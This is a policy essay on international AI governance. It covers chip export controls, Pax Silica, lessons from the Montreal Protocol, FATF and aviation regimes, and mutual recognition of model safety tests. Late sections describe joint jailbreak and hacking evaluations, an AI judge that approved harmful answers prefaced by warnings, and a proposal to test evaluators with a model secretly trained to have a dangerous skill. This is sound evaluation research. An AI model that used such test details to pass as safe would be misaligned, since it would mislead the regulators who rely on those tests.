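Pax Silica organises suppliers as well as buyers. When it launched in December 2025, the signatories of its founding declaration promised to keep supplies for the AI industry stable, cooperate on chips, minerals and data infrastructure, and respond together to unfair practices such as dumping, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. KBS World, a South Korean broadcaster, described the aim as countering China. The State Department said at the time that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" and was not trying to isolate any country, VOA reported.

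The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is more detailed on protection. Its signatories agree that economic security is fundamental to national security, and that sensitive technology includes software, materials and knowledge as well as goods. They also reaffirm that they will cooperate to enforce their policies on who may have access to it. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reproduces the text, lists five proposed working groups, on policies that favour innovation, AI adoption, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and security and resilience. The last could in principle take up model testing, but the declaration does not assign it that task.

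Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report cited in News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Of these, the Netherlands matters most for supply because it produces chip-making machines. Israel's government welcomed the declaration as "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which countries protect their technology together and depend less on outside suppliers, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*.

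Signing did not bring better access to chips. On the same day, BIS announced the rule that put Singapore, a founding member, on its list of countries with a high risk of diversion. The rule also made it harder for factories to ship some advanced chips designed by Israeli companies. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS had not already approved. The United Arab Emirates, which also signed, got better terms. It needs licences too, but BIS exempts dealings that involve only pre-approved companies and presumes that it will approve the rest. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) connects this policy to a separate July 2026 rule favouring the country. The UAE's terms therefore seem to come from its own dealings with Washington, not from Pax Silica.

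The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, has a commercial purpose. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data storage, models and applications for particular countries, and the government can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Each package must include security and cybersecurity measures and comply with American export controls. The order does not require anyone to test the models for dangerous abilities. Its stated goals are to extend American leadership in AI and to reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries.

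Pax Silica and the export programme both favour customers that will protect American technology and, preferably, choose it over Chinese technology. Neither requires complete loyalty, since Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Security measures help safety somewhat, because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but they do nothing to stop customers from training a dangerous model themselves.

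### Why supply might persuade outsiders

Members can withhold chips from a country that stays outside, which avoids the free-rider problem. Access to chips is most attractive to governments that want large data centres, and developers escaping strict rules would be most likely to move to those countries.

G42, of the United Arab Emirates, is the best example of a foreign company changing course to get American technology. Under American pressure, it agreed to phase out Chinese hardware, including Huawei's, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. A month later, G42 signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and it later published a safety framework. Its decision to drop Huawei is good evidence that access to American technology can persuade a company to side with the United States. The case is much weaker evidence that access can secure safety commitments, because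 nobody has shown that G42's access depended on signing the ones in Seoul, and companies with no such bargain signed them as well.

Chinese developers still want American chips, judging by their rentals in Southeast Asia and the delays at Zhipu when renting became harder. The United States could therefore offer access to chips in return for safety testing, but it has not tried. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales came with a fee for the American government, and BIS reviews applications on national security grounds without considering how carefully the buyer tests its models.

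### Substitutes, sudden withdrawal and mixed motives

A buyer that fears losing its supply has a reason to develop its own. China has spent heavily on domestic chips since the American controls began in 2022. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. By then, the Chinese government was willing to forgo some of the chips it could still buy, so Washington has less leverage from threatening to withhold them.

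Supporters of the H200 sales use the same reasoning to argue for selling more. They say a steady supply of good but not top-tier American chips keeps Chinese developers dependent and takes customers away from Huawei. That may be right, but it also gives those developers more computing power, and a supplier that never refuses anyone has no leverage. With its warning about Ascend chips, BIS tries to discourage use of the substitutes directly, and foreign buyers may comply, but the Chinese government has no reason to.

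Substitutes for chips take years to catch up, so the threat to withhold chips is probably still strong today and will weaken later. Substitutes for finished models catch up faster, and Chinese open-weight models, perhaps helped by distillation, are only months behind. A government that lost access to Fable 5 in June could have switched many of its systems to a Chinese model that Washington cannot turn off.

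Access is also hard to trade for a lasting commitment, because the supplier can withdraw it at will. The June order took effect without notice or published reasons and affected allies and rivals alike. Suppose a country accepts years of inspections in exchange for access to American models. If the Commerce Department can end that access with a letter in an afternoon, the country has received less than it bargained for and will probably offer less next time. The chip rules have also been unstable. The country tiers lasted four months, and the advice on rentals was reversed in November. In its announcement, BIS described the November rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

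Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but only through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The same kind of process would make access more valuable to foreign buyers without reducing safety much. It would include a published list of grounds for cutting off supply, notice except in emergencies and a right of appeal.

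The most damaging objection is that foreign governments may doubt the supplier's motives and treat any safety condition as one more demand in a trade negotiation. If advanced chips are too dangerous to sell to China, a 25 per cent fee does not make them safer. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) observes that the United States increasingly used export controls in this period for foreign policy, and less often for national security alone. The United States is also poorly placed to impose a safety condition, because it has no binding federal safety standard for frontier models and would be asking countries such as Malaysia to require tests that it does not require at home.

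China's foreign ministry made its own version of the argument about motives when it responded to the San Francisco Declaration, saying that AI should benefit all humanity and that countries should not be divided along ideological lines, according to VOA. China has its own interests too, since its companies also sell AI abroad and WAICO's functions include matching suppliers with buyers. But many developing countries will find the complaint persuasive if the American offer excludes them or requires them to avoid Chinese products.

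Competition between the United States and China as suppliers also makes safety terms harder to impose. If the United States required buyers to accept inspections and China did not, some would choose China. The American AI Exports Program exists partly to prevent that, so its managers have a reason to keep conditions light. The two governments could remove the problem by requiring the same tests, but they have not even announced an exchange of testing methods.

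The United States could start with its own licences. Under the November rule, data centres abroad already have to know their customers, pass on records and seek permission when the use of their chips changes. BIS could also require them to report any training run above a set size, whatever the customer's nationality, and to refuse customers that had not arranged an independent evaluation. A data centre in Johor would then have to check that the Malaysian company in the table had arranged one before renting it 5,000 chips. Someone would still have to decide which evaluations were good enough. Governments abroad would be more likely to accept these requirements if American data centres had to follow them too.

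## Have penalties and rewards brought outsiders into other international regimes?

A government deciding whether to join a regime can compare what it would lose outside with what it would pay inside. Outside, it loses part of the value of its trade with members, and any aid reserved for states that join. Inside, it pays for compliance, less whatever its own compliance is worth to it. It gains by joining if

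p × s × T + A > C

T is the value of the state's foreign trade, s is the share of that trade it does with members, and p is the fraction of the value of its trade with members that it loses when they penalise it. A is the aid for joining, and C is the net cost of compliance. The formula omits the benefits of other states' compliance because the state enjoys them whether it joins or not.

Suppose four states each do $100 billion of foreign trade a year, $40 billion of it with the founding members and $20 billion with each of the other three. The penalty costs an outsider 5 per cent of its trade with members, and nobody offers aid.

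| State | Net cost of compliance | Trade with members when it decides | Loss from staying out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $1.5 billion | $40 billion | $2 billion | Joins |
| Q | $2.5 billion | $60 billion | $3 billion | Joins |
| R | $3.5 billion | $80 billion | $4 billion | Joins |
| S | $6 billion | $100 billion | $5 billion | Stays out |

Only P would join the founders without prompting. Once P joined, Q would face more pressure to join, and once Q joined, so would R. S would stay out even if the other three joined, unless it received slightly more than $1 billion a year in aid. Aid can also start the process. If compliance cost P $2.1 billion, no state would join without aid, but giving P $200 million would bring in three states. P would then have reason to stay even if the aid stopped, because it would be doing $80 billion of trade with members.

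Trade penalties may never persuade a state with a large home market to join. Suppose compliance costs 2 per cent of national output, and the penalty equals 5 per cent of an outsider's trade with members. A country whose foreign trade equals its output will join once members account for more than 40 per cent of that trade. If its trade equals a fifth of output, the penalty can never exceed 1 per cent of output, so the country will stay out even if every other country joins. Foreign trade equals about a quarter of output in the United States, more than a third in China and about three times output in Singapore.

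### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known study of this kind, Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015), divided the world into 15 regions and modelled a club for cutting carbon emissions. Members would all set a minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on every import from non-members. The study tested 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) with 11 tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. For each version, a computer changed the membership of randomly chosen regions and kept any change that benefited every region that switched. It stopped when it could find no more such changes, or when the same memberships kept recurring.

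With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $12.50 or $25, a tariff of 2 per cent was enough for full or nearly full participation. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff secured more than 90 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring everyone in, because a higher carbon price raises the cost of joining without raising the penalty for staying out. With middling tariffs at that price, so many regions stayed out that the world's average carbon price ended up lower than with a $50 target.

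In Nordhaus's figures, most of the United States' incentive to join a carbon-pricing club came from the tariffs it could then charge countries still outside. He assumed a $25 carbon price and a club that already included the other rich countries. Without a tariff, the United States was $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4 per cent tariff, it was $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Joining avoided a trade loss of $15.6 billion and brought in $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on non-members. That second gain disappears once everyone has joined. A ban on uncertified AI products would raise no revenue, so it would offer new members no such reward.

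The main criticism is that Nordhaus assumed outsiders would not retaliate, because governments would first amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. If retaliation only cancelled the $36.7 billion gain, the American advantage from joining would fall to $7.4 billion, and harsher retaliation could eliminate it. President Trump made threats over the EU's fine on Google, so the United States would almost certainly retaliate against a tariff on all its exports.

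The model also leaves out ideology and domestic politics and covers only a single period. Its results at the higher carbon prices change noticeably if cutting emissions costs more or less than assumed. Nordhaus presents it as an extended example, not a proposal, and warns of the danger to the trading system. Governments have not tested the idea. The G7 founded a Climate Club in 2022, but its members charge outsiders no tariff.

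Nordhaus preferred a tariff on all imports to a duty on the carbon in each product, because the duty would miss most emissions. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, for example, so a foreign duty would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. Bans on AI products would similarly have little effect on a laboratory that works mainly for its home market or its government. A general tariff would put pressure on that laboratory's country without anyone having to trace which AI models were used to design its exports. It would also punish farmers and carmakers for their government's AI policy, and Nordhaus wrote that the approach "should not be used for every worthy initiative".

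Partial success is also less useful in AI than in climate policy. A climate club that 13 of 15 regions join can achieve much of its aim, since each ton of carbon does about the same damage wherever it comes from. An AI regime may achieve little with 13 of 15 states if the missing two are the United States and China.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the best example of penalties and aid working together. From January 1990, its parties had to stop importing the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons from countries outside it, and by 1993 they had to stop exporting to those countries. Parties also agreed to bar refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols and three other kinds of product containing these chemicals. An outsider could escape the bans by proving that it met the protocol's limits, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures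 in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

South Korea, which joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, is the clearest case of a country responding to the penalties. It made 52 per cent of the controlled chemicals it used in 1990, up from 36 per cent a year earlier, and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the parties were considering a further ban on products made with CFCs, even if the products contained none.

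A year later the parties dropped the idea of that further ban. Their experts had concluded that the chemicals left no detectable trace in many products, including electronics, and that testing other products for them would cost far more than it was worth. The threat of the ban had therefore helped persuade South Korea before anyone established that the ban was impractical. An AI regime could not rely on a similar threat, because exporters already know that customs officers cannot tell which model designed a product.

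Penalties did much less to attract poorer countries to the Montreal Protocol. Few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990, and India and China made their participation conditional on funding. The parties set up a fund to cover the extra costs of compliance, with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and another $80 million when India and China joined. Membership then rose quickly, reaching 163 countries by 1997 and 198 parties today, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Agreement Dashboard*. Aid brought in India and China, which had large home markets and had not been swayed by the prospect of lost trade, and their accession increased the pressure on other countries to join.

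The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of the Montreal Protocol's fund and its trade bans. Countries also had ten extra years to comply, help with new technology, and a direct interest in the ozone layer. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a study of 647 environmental treaties, finds that those with more trade restrictions later attracted more members and more amendments. But negotiators may have put such restrictions into treaties that were likely to grow anyway. The study also cites researchers who dispute that the trade bans made the Montreal Protocol more attractive to join.

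There is firmer causal evidence that trade terms affect what states do after joining. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* finds that new regional trade agreements increased the use of ozone-depleting chemicals relative to the Montreal Protocol's targets, but that clauses on those chemicals offset the increase. Joining alone did not bring an immediate cut. Between 1986 and 1994, China's use of the main CFCs and halons rose by 95 per cent and India's almost tripled. The Protocol allowed these increases by giving developing countries extra time to comply.

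The agreement was probably workable mainly because substitutes for CFCs were available. American industries had insisted that no affordable alternatives existed, but in 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer, said it could sell replacements in volume within five years if it had a reason to. Some electronics companies then found that they could clean circuit boards more cheaply without CFCs. In AI, similar substitutes exist only under modest rules such as testing requirements, since a tested model can replace an untested one at limited cost.

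### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Trager and colleagues modelled their certification scheme partly on it. FATF evaluates countries and publishes two lists three times a year. The grey list names countries that have serious weaknesses but have promised to correct them, and the black list names the countries that pose the highest risk.

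The grey list had 22 names in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). In June the FATF added two countries and removed two, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). On 30 October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco, which left 18. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remained on the black list, as National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports.

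The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but grey-listing a country does not oblige banks to apply stricter checks to every customer from there. Grey-listing puts pressure on a country because banks are cautious. A bank in New York or London that handles payments for foreign banks may decide that business with a grey-listed country is no longer worth the trouble.

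*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) measured the effect in 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. It compared money flows before and after each listing, controlling for other influences, and tested for a sudden change on the publication date. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at publication. The losses were concentrated in developing and emerging economies and in those most open to trade, as the formula predicts.

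Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list. Banks that have closed a relationship find it costly to rebuild. A slow recovery makes listing a stronger threat to countries not yet on the list, but gives listed countries less reward for reform.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) also found a large fall in inflows, but several earlier studies found little or none. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute the weak results partly to annual data, which can hide a sudden change, and partly to banks reacting before the official announcement. Some banks may also ignore the lists because they already buy detailed information on individual customers.

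The lists have had a clearer effect on legislation. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. Fear of the financial penalty can lead governments to pass these laws even if they never suffer the full penalty.

Enforcement of money laundering laws has lagged far behind their adoption. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96 per cent of states fully or largely meet the requirement to make money laundering a crime, yet field experiments show that banks often fail to screen customers properly, including in wealthy countries. In the least developed countries, evaluators gave low effectiveness ratings to 84 per cent of the outcomes they assessed, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire,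 DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. An AI regime that used the same method would probably lead many governments to pass a testing law, but far fewer to employ people who could test a model.

Listing a country can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the problem. Just Security reports that donors and banks sometimes treat an entire grey-listed country as high-risk and delay money for civil society groups. A public list of countries with weak AI oversight might similarly lead cloud companies to stop serving universities and hospitals there.

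The FATF's influence depends on a few large banks that nearly every country needs for international payments, and on the governments that regulate those banks. AI has a similar bottleneck in chip designers and cloud companies. But a list has little influence without support from the strongest states. In 2019 the European Commission proposed its own money-laundering list, which included Saudi Arabia and four US territories. The EU's member governments rejected it after Saudi Arabia and the United States objected, as *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) discusses.

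### Aviation ratings

The US Federal Aviation Administration has rated other countries' aviation regulators since 1992. It checks whether each regulator meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, rather than inspecting individual airlines. If a country falls into the lower category, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on that country's airlines under their own flight numbers.

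Almost every state belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), so US air safety ratings put pressure on members that comply badly rather than recruit outsiders. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021. Its airlines, which depend heavily on American routes, could not add flights to the United States, while American competitors could still add flights to Mexico. The government changed its aviation law and regained the rating in September 2023.

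Thailand took more than nine years to reverse its US downgrade, from December 2015 to April 2025. Thai Airways had ended its last American route weeks before the downgrade, so the restriction cost it very little. After a 2015 ICAO audit also found problems, Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights. Thailand moved much faster on those problems, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. We would expect these different speeds if lost trade mattered, but these cases do not prove that the ratings caused the reforms.

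The ratings are possible because governments have written detailed aviation standards together since the 1940s. A regulator that fails an assessment can use those standards to find out what to fix. AI has no equivalent standards, so a country that received a low AI rating today could reasonably object that the assessors had made up the criteria themselves.

### Port inspections

The main conventions on safety and pollution at sea require member states to treat ships from non-member states no more favourably than ships from member states. An inspector in a member state's port can therefore detain an unsafe ship even if the country where it is registered never accepted the rules.

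Fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to coordinate these inspections, and other regions later did the same. The European group, which now includes Canada, carries out roughly 17,000 inspections a year and detains about 4% of the ships it inspects. It checks ships more often if their country of registration has a poor record, and it can ban a ship after repeated detentions.

Inspection makes it less important whether a state joins, because its shipowners are not exempt if it stays out. Unlike a blanket trade ban, inspection also does not punish careful owners for their government's choice. States with about 99 per cent of world merchant tonnage now belong to the main safety convention, though they had many reasons to join besides inspections.

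Fishing offers better evidence that restrictions on ships can bring states into a regime. Members of the Atlantic tuna convention limited imports of tuna caught by vessels registered in non-member states. According to *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, the owners of those vessels pressed their governments to join, and Belize, Honduras, Panama, Sierra Leone, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines reformed their fisheries and became members.

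Both methods work because a ship has a name, an owner and a country of registration, and must eventually enter a port. An online AI model can serve customers from anywhere, and a copy on someone's computer has no registration. The closest equivalent to a port is a large data centre, where the host government could check training runs by both members and outsiders. But a state with enough data centres of its own could avoid foreign checks by keeping its developers' training runs at home.

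### How AI compares

The older regimes had different strengths, but all of them had support from the largest powers.

| Regime | Agreed standards | Traceable goods | Few essential suppliers | Substitutes for what the rules restrict | Support from the largest powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes for the chemicals, no for goods made with them | Yes, the chemical companies | Yes | Yes |
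| FATF | Yes | Partly, since owners can hide behind companies | Yes, the large international banks | Not essential | Yes |
| Aviation ratings | Yes | Yes | No, but a few very large markets | Not essential | Yes |
| Port inspections | Yes | Yes | No, but ports that ships cannot avoid | Not essential | Yes |
| Frontier AI in December 2026 | No | Yes for large chip shipments, mostly no for products and copied models | Yes for chips, less so for models | Yes for untested models, no for the most capable ones | No |

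Governments could write AI standards, and chips already give them something to trace and withhold. The lack of support from the largest powers is harder to overcome. If the United States and China stay out, the members account for a smaller share of world trade, so every other outsider has less to lose. Their home markets also make the two countries the best able to withstand a penalty.

With American cooperation, chip restrictions could still put strong pressure on a country such as Malaysia, and aid could help persuade others. The ozone fund's $240 million was enough for its first three years because the chemicals were replaceable, but a similar sum would not persuade a government to give up a lead in AI that it considers vital to its security.

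If an AI regime has to rely on trade penalties, Nordhaus's results are another reason to start with duties that cost little. A demand to stop training the most capable models would be expensive to meet, like his $100 carbon price.

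## When can one country rely on another's safety assessment?

Recognising foreign assessments would spare developers from repeating the same tests in every country, and would help small countries that have no testers of their own. But a government that relies on a foreign assessment takes on the assessor's mistakes.

### One model, four kinds of recognition

People use the term "mutual recognition" for four different arrangements. Suppose a developer in country A wants to sell a new model in country B. A laboratory in country A gives the model 40 hacking tasks, and the model completes 12. Country A's regulator accepts up to 15 if the developer monitors its users, but country B's regulator accepts up to 10.

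| What B does | What B relies on | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the test report | The laboratory's count of 12 | B applies its own limit and refuses the model, but the developer need not repeat the test |
| Accepts the approval | A's decision to allow the model | The model goes on sale in B, although it exceeds B's limit |
| Finds A's rules equivalent | A's limit and monitoring duty, in place of B's limit | Any developer that complies with A's rules can sell in B, including this one |
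| Receives the results without legal effect | Nothing | B learns the score, but the developer must still go through B's whole procedure |

Accepting the report requires B to trust one laboratory. Accepting the approval also requires B to trust the judgement of A's regulator, which in this case tolerates more risk. A finding of equivalence requires the most trust, because it covers models that nobody has built yet and depends on A continuing to enforce its law. It resembles the certification of whole countries, except that B makes the finding instead of an international body. Any of these arrangements can be one-way, or mutual if A does the same for B.

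### What the law allows now

Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows a body in another country to carry out conformity assessments, which check whether a product meets the legal standard. The EU must have an agreement with that country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. Under such an agreement with Canada, for example, a Canadian body could examine a Canadian company's software for detecting cancer in scans and issue the certificate the software needs for sale in Europe.

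This route does not cover the general-purpose model underneath the software. The Act requires outside certificates only for some high-risk systems, such as AI in certain medical devices. The provider of a general-purpose model evaluates the model itself, and the AI Office supervises the provider, so a foreign body has no certificate to issue. The Union does not appear to have concluded any agreement on AI under Article 39, and it has had little reason to do so quickly because it has postponed the high-risk rules.

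The EU's voluntary code of practice gives foreign testers more opportunity to evaluate models. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the code requires signatories to have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model resembles one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. A laboratory in Singapore could do this work, but the AI Office would not have to accept its findings.

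Many other industries rely on accreditation, in which a national body checks that a laboratory or certifier is competent. These bodies inspect one another and agree to accept one another's decisions as equal to their own, so a buyer in Brazil can accept a test from an accredited laboratory in Japan. The two main international networks, one for laboratories and one for certifiers, merged in January 2026.

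Accredited certifiers already assess AI companies. In January 2025, one certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such a certificate shows that a company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but not how any model performed in a test of dangerous abilities. Accreditation bodies also have no agreed standard for judging the laboratories that run those tests. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* cites a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards, so governments would also have to agree on which ones count.

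Trade and digital agreements do little to help one country rely on another's safety assessment. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, commits its parties only to "endeavour to promote" frameworks for trusted and safe AI. Singapore and the United States have published a table matching the parts of their voluntary AI frameworks, which helps a company using one to follow the other. Neither document requires a government to accept another country's test.

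The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30 per cent of 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. That measure combines the three and covers more than frontier models, so probably far fewer countries have a working system for recognising model tests.

### Where the rules agree

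B is unlikely to find A's rules equivalent unless both countries want roughly the same protection. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine ask developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce the risks of their models. CSIS says they agree largely because the same companies, researchers and campaigners worked on several of the texts, so the agreement is weaker evidence of a broad consensus than it seems.

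The American laws concentrate on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The EU code also covers dangers to society, such as large-scale manipulation. The EU could therefore accept a Californian assessment of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but it would still need someone to assess the model for manipulation.

US states also differ over who should do the testing. Illinois requires outside audits, while California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Legislators in both of those states put a stronger duty in a draft and then removed it.

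Binding duties to test are rare elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) covers the EU and 19 other places that, by its definition, have no frontier developer. It lists 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI, only six of them in binding law. Two of the six apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. The study's abstract counts only the EU's duty, so South Korea's inclusion is debatable.

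Of the 136 provisions, 90 let organisations assess themselves and 30 allow an independent outsider to do it; some allow both. Most specify a type of test but no pass mark. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Fewer than a quarter of the separate provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the results to a named authority.

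Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on EU law, which favours the EU in the comparison but does not explain why binding duties are so scarce elsewhere. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted mandatory testing rules, but none had passed them when the study closed in July. In most of these places, a foreign government would find no approval to recognise, and often no safety report either.

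### What the joint tests found

Government testers have begun to work together. The network of AI safety institutes, which Britain coordinates through its technology department, DSIT, has published three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Leaders | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | An open Llama model from Meta | Several, including Swahili and Yoruba | A trial of how to test together |
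| February 2025, language part | Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Ten | Requests involving crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Singapore | Two unnamed models acting as agents | Nine | 156 tasks in each language |
| July 2025, hacking | Britain | Two unnamed open models | Not compared | 119 tasks from two public collections |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first testing exercise as a proof of concept. The later exercises were also meant more to improve testing methods than to rate models, and they show how much a result depends on who scores it.

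In the February exercise, first an AI model and then people judged whether each answer was acceptable. The AI and human judgements differed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu, but on no more than 5 per cent in four of the ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The AI judge often approved answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

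The gap was wider for agents, whose actions are harder to follow than a single answer. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI judge disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and another on 23 to 41 per cent, depending on the language.

Human reviewers also disagreed with one another. Four South Korean reviewers often reached different verdicts, and some changed their minds on a second reading. A French reviewer found one answer detailed enough to be dangerous, while a reviewer of a similar answer in English did not.

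Some differences came from national law rather than mistakes, since a test that makes sense under one country's law can be meaningless under another's. One request concerned copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, and the Canadian team pointed out that its copyright had already expired in Canada.

Results also changed from one attempt to the next. British, EU and Australian testers gave each model ten attempts at every hacking task. One model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier collection on some attempts but not on others. Two competent laboratories that tried each task only once could therefore report different scores. Results became steadier with more attempts, but Seah and colleagues found little further improvement after about five. A setting that makes output more random lowered one model's success rate but barely affected the other's.

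The exercises provide less evidence about differences between laboratories, because the leading institutes ran most of the tests. In February, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and the other institutes mostly translated the requests and checked the answers. Japan and Australia also ran the tests in one language each.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reviews the published record of every member and finds no sign that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three exercises. Kenyan staff wrote ten fraud tasks for the July test, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools, which were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Canada is a rich country, so money alone does not explain the division of work. The records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

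The United States took no part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later one. In their view, independent evaluators must be free to choose their methods and publish their findings, and must be able to run and repeat the tests and keep working over time. Taking part in a joint exercise does not show that an institute could check another institute's result on its own.

### Medicine factories and the 737 MAX

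The United States and the European Union rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. They agreed to do so in 1998, but the arrangement did not start working until November 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examined how well each EU country's inspectors worked before relying on them. It had approved eight countries by November 2017 and all 28 by July 2019. European importers could then also stop retesting batches of medicine that an American manufacturer had already tested.

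The agreement lets the FDA skip many routine inspections in the EU and send its inspectors to countries it knows less well. In August 2019, about 26 per cent of the factories making active ingredients for the American market were in the EU, more than a third of all those abroad. The share the FDA skips may be smaller, because it can still inspect any factory it chooses. The agreement covers only factual reports, and each side still judges for itself whether a medicine is safe and should be approved.

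Aviation regulators went further and relied on each other's approvals. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the European regulator examined selected features of new American aircraft and accepted the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) findings on the rest. The FAA left much of the detailed checking to Boeing employees. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and important FAA officials did not know how powerful Boeing had made it. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

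China and the EU grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but the European regulator did its own review and test flights and didn't clear it until January 2021. The European regulator also said it would examine more of each new American design itself.

The regulators abroad had relied on a chain that ended with the manufacturer. AI approvals would often rely on a similar chain, because many of the provisions Schwab and colleagues counted let organisations test themselves. A government should therefore find out who ran a test before accepting a foreign regulator's conclusion.

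### The weakest assessor

Recognizing other countries' assessments can lower protection everywhere to the level of the least careful member. Suppose ten countries each have an assessor, and a developer applies to sell a dangerous model. Nine assessors would wrongly approve it 5 per cent of the time, and the tenth 40 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Chance that the model goes on sale in a careful country |
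|---|---|
| Each country decides for itself | 5% |
| One approval counts everywhere, and officials choose the assessor at random | 8.5% |
| One approval counts everywhere, and the developer chooses the weakest assessor | 40% |
| One approval counts everywhere, and the developer can try all ten | 62% |
| The developer needs approval from the weakest assessor and a careful one | 2% |

The developer can keep applying until one assessor approves the model, so it does not need to know which assessor is weak. Even if all ten were careful, a developer that applied to each would get approval about 40 per cent of the time. Members can prevent this by sharing every application and refusal, and by treating a refusal as final until the developer changes the model.

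The last two figures in the table assume that the assessors make their mistakes independently, so requiring two approvals may be less safe than it looks. If both assessors use the same test and it misses the danger, the second approval adds almost no protection, and the 2 per cent could rise to as much as 5. Assessors should therefore share enough of their methods to compare results, while each keeps some tests of its own.

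### What frontier models would need

A useful agreement would start with comparable tests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, the network advises paying attention both to how testers produce a model's outputs and to how they score them. In the hacking example, A and B would have to agree on the tools the model could use, its computing budget, the number of attempts and what counted as success. The laboratory would report the range of its results as well as the average, and keep logs that B could check.

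Members could also check how well each AI institute's tests work. Accreditation bodies already send identical samples to several laboratories and compare the results. Members could likewise give the institutes a model secretly trained to have a dangerous skill. An institute that failed to find the skill would lose recognition for that type of test until it improved. Measured error rates would then replace the invented ones in the table.

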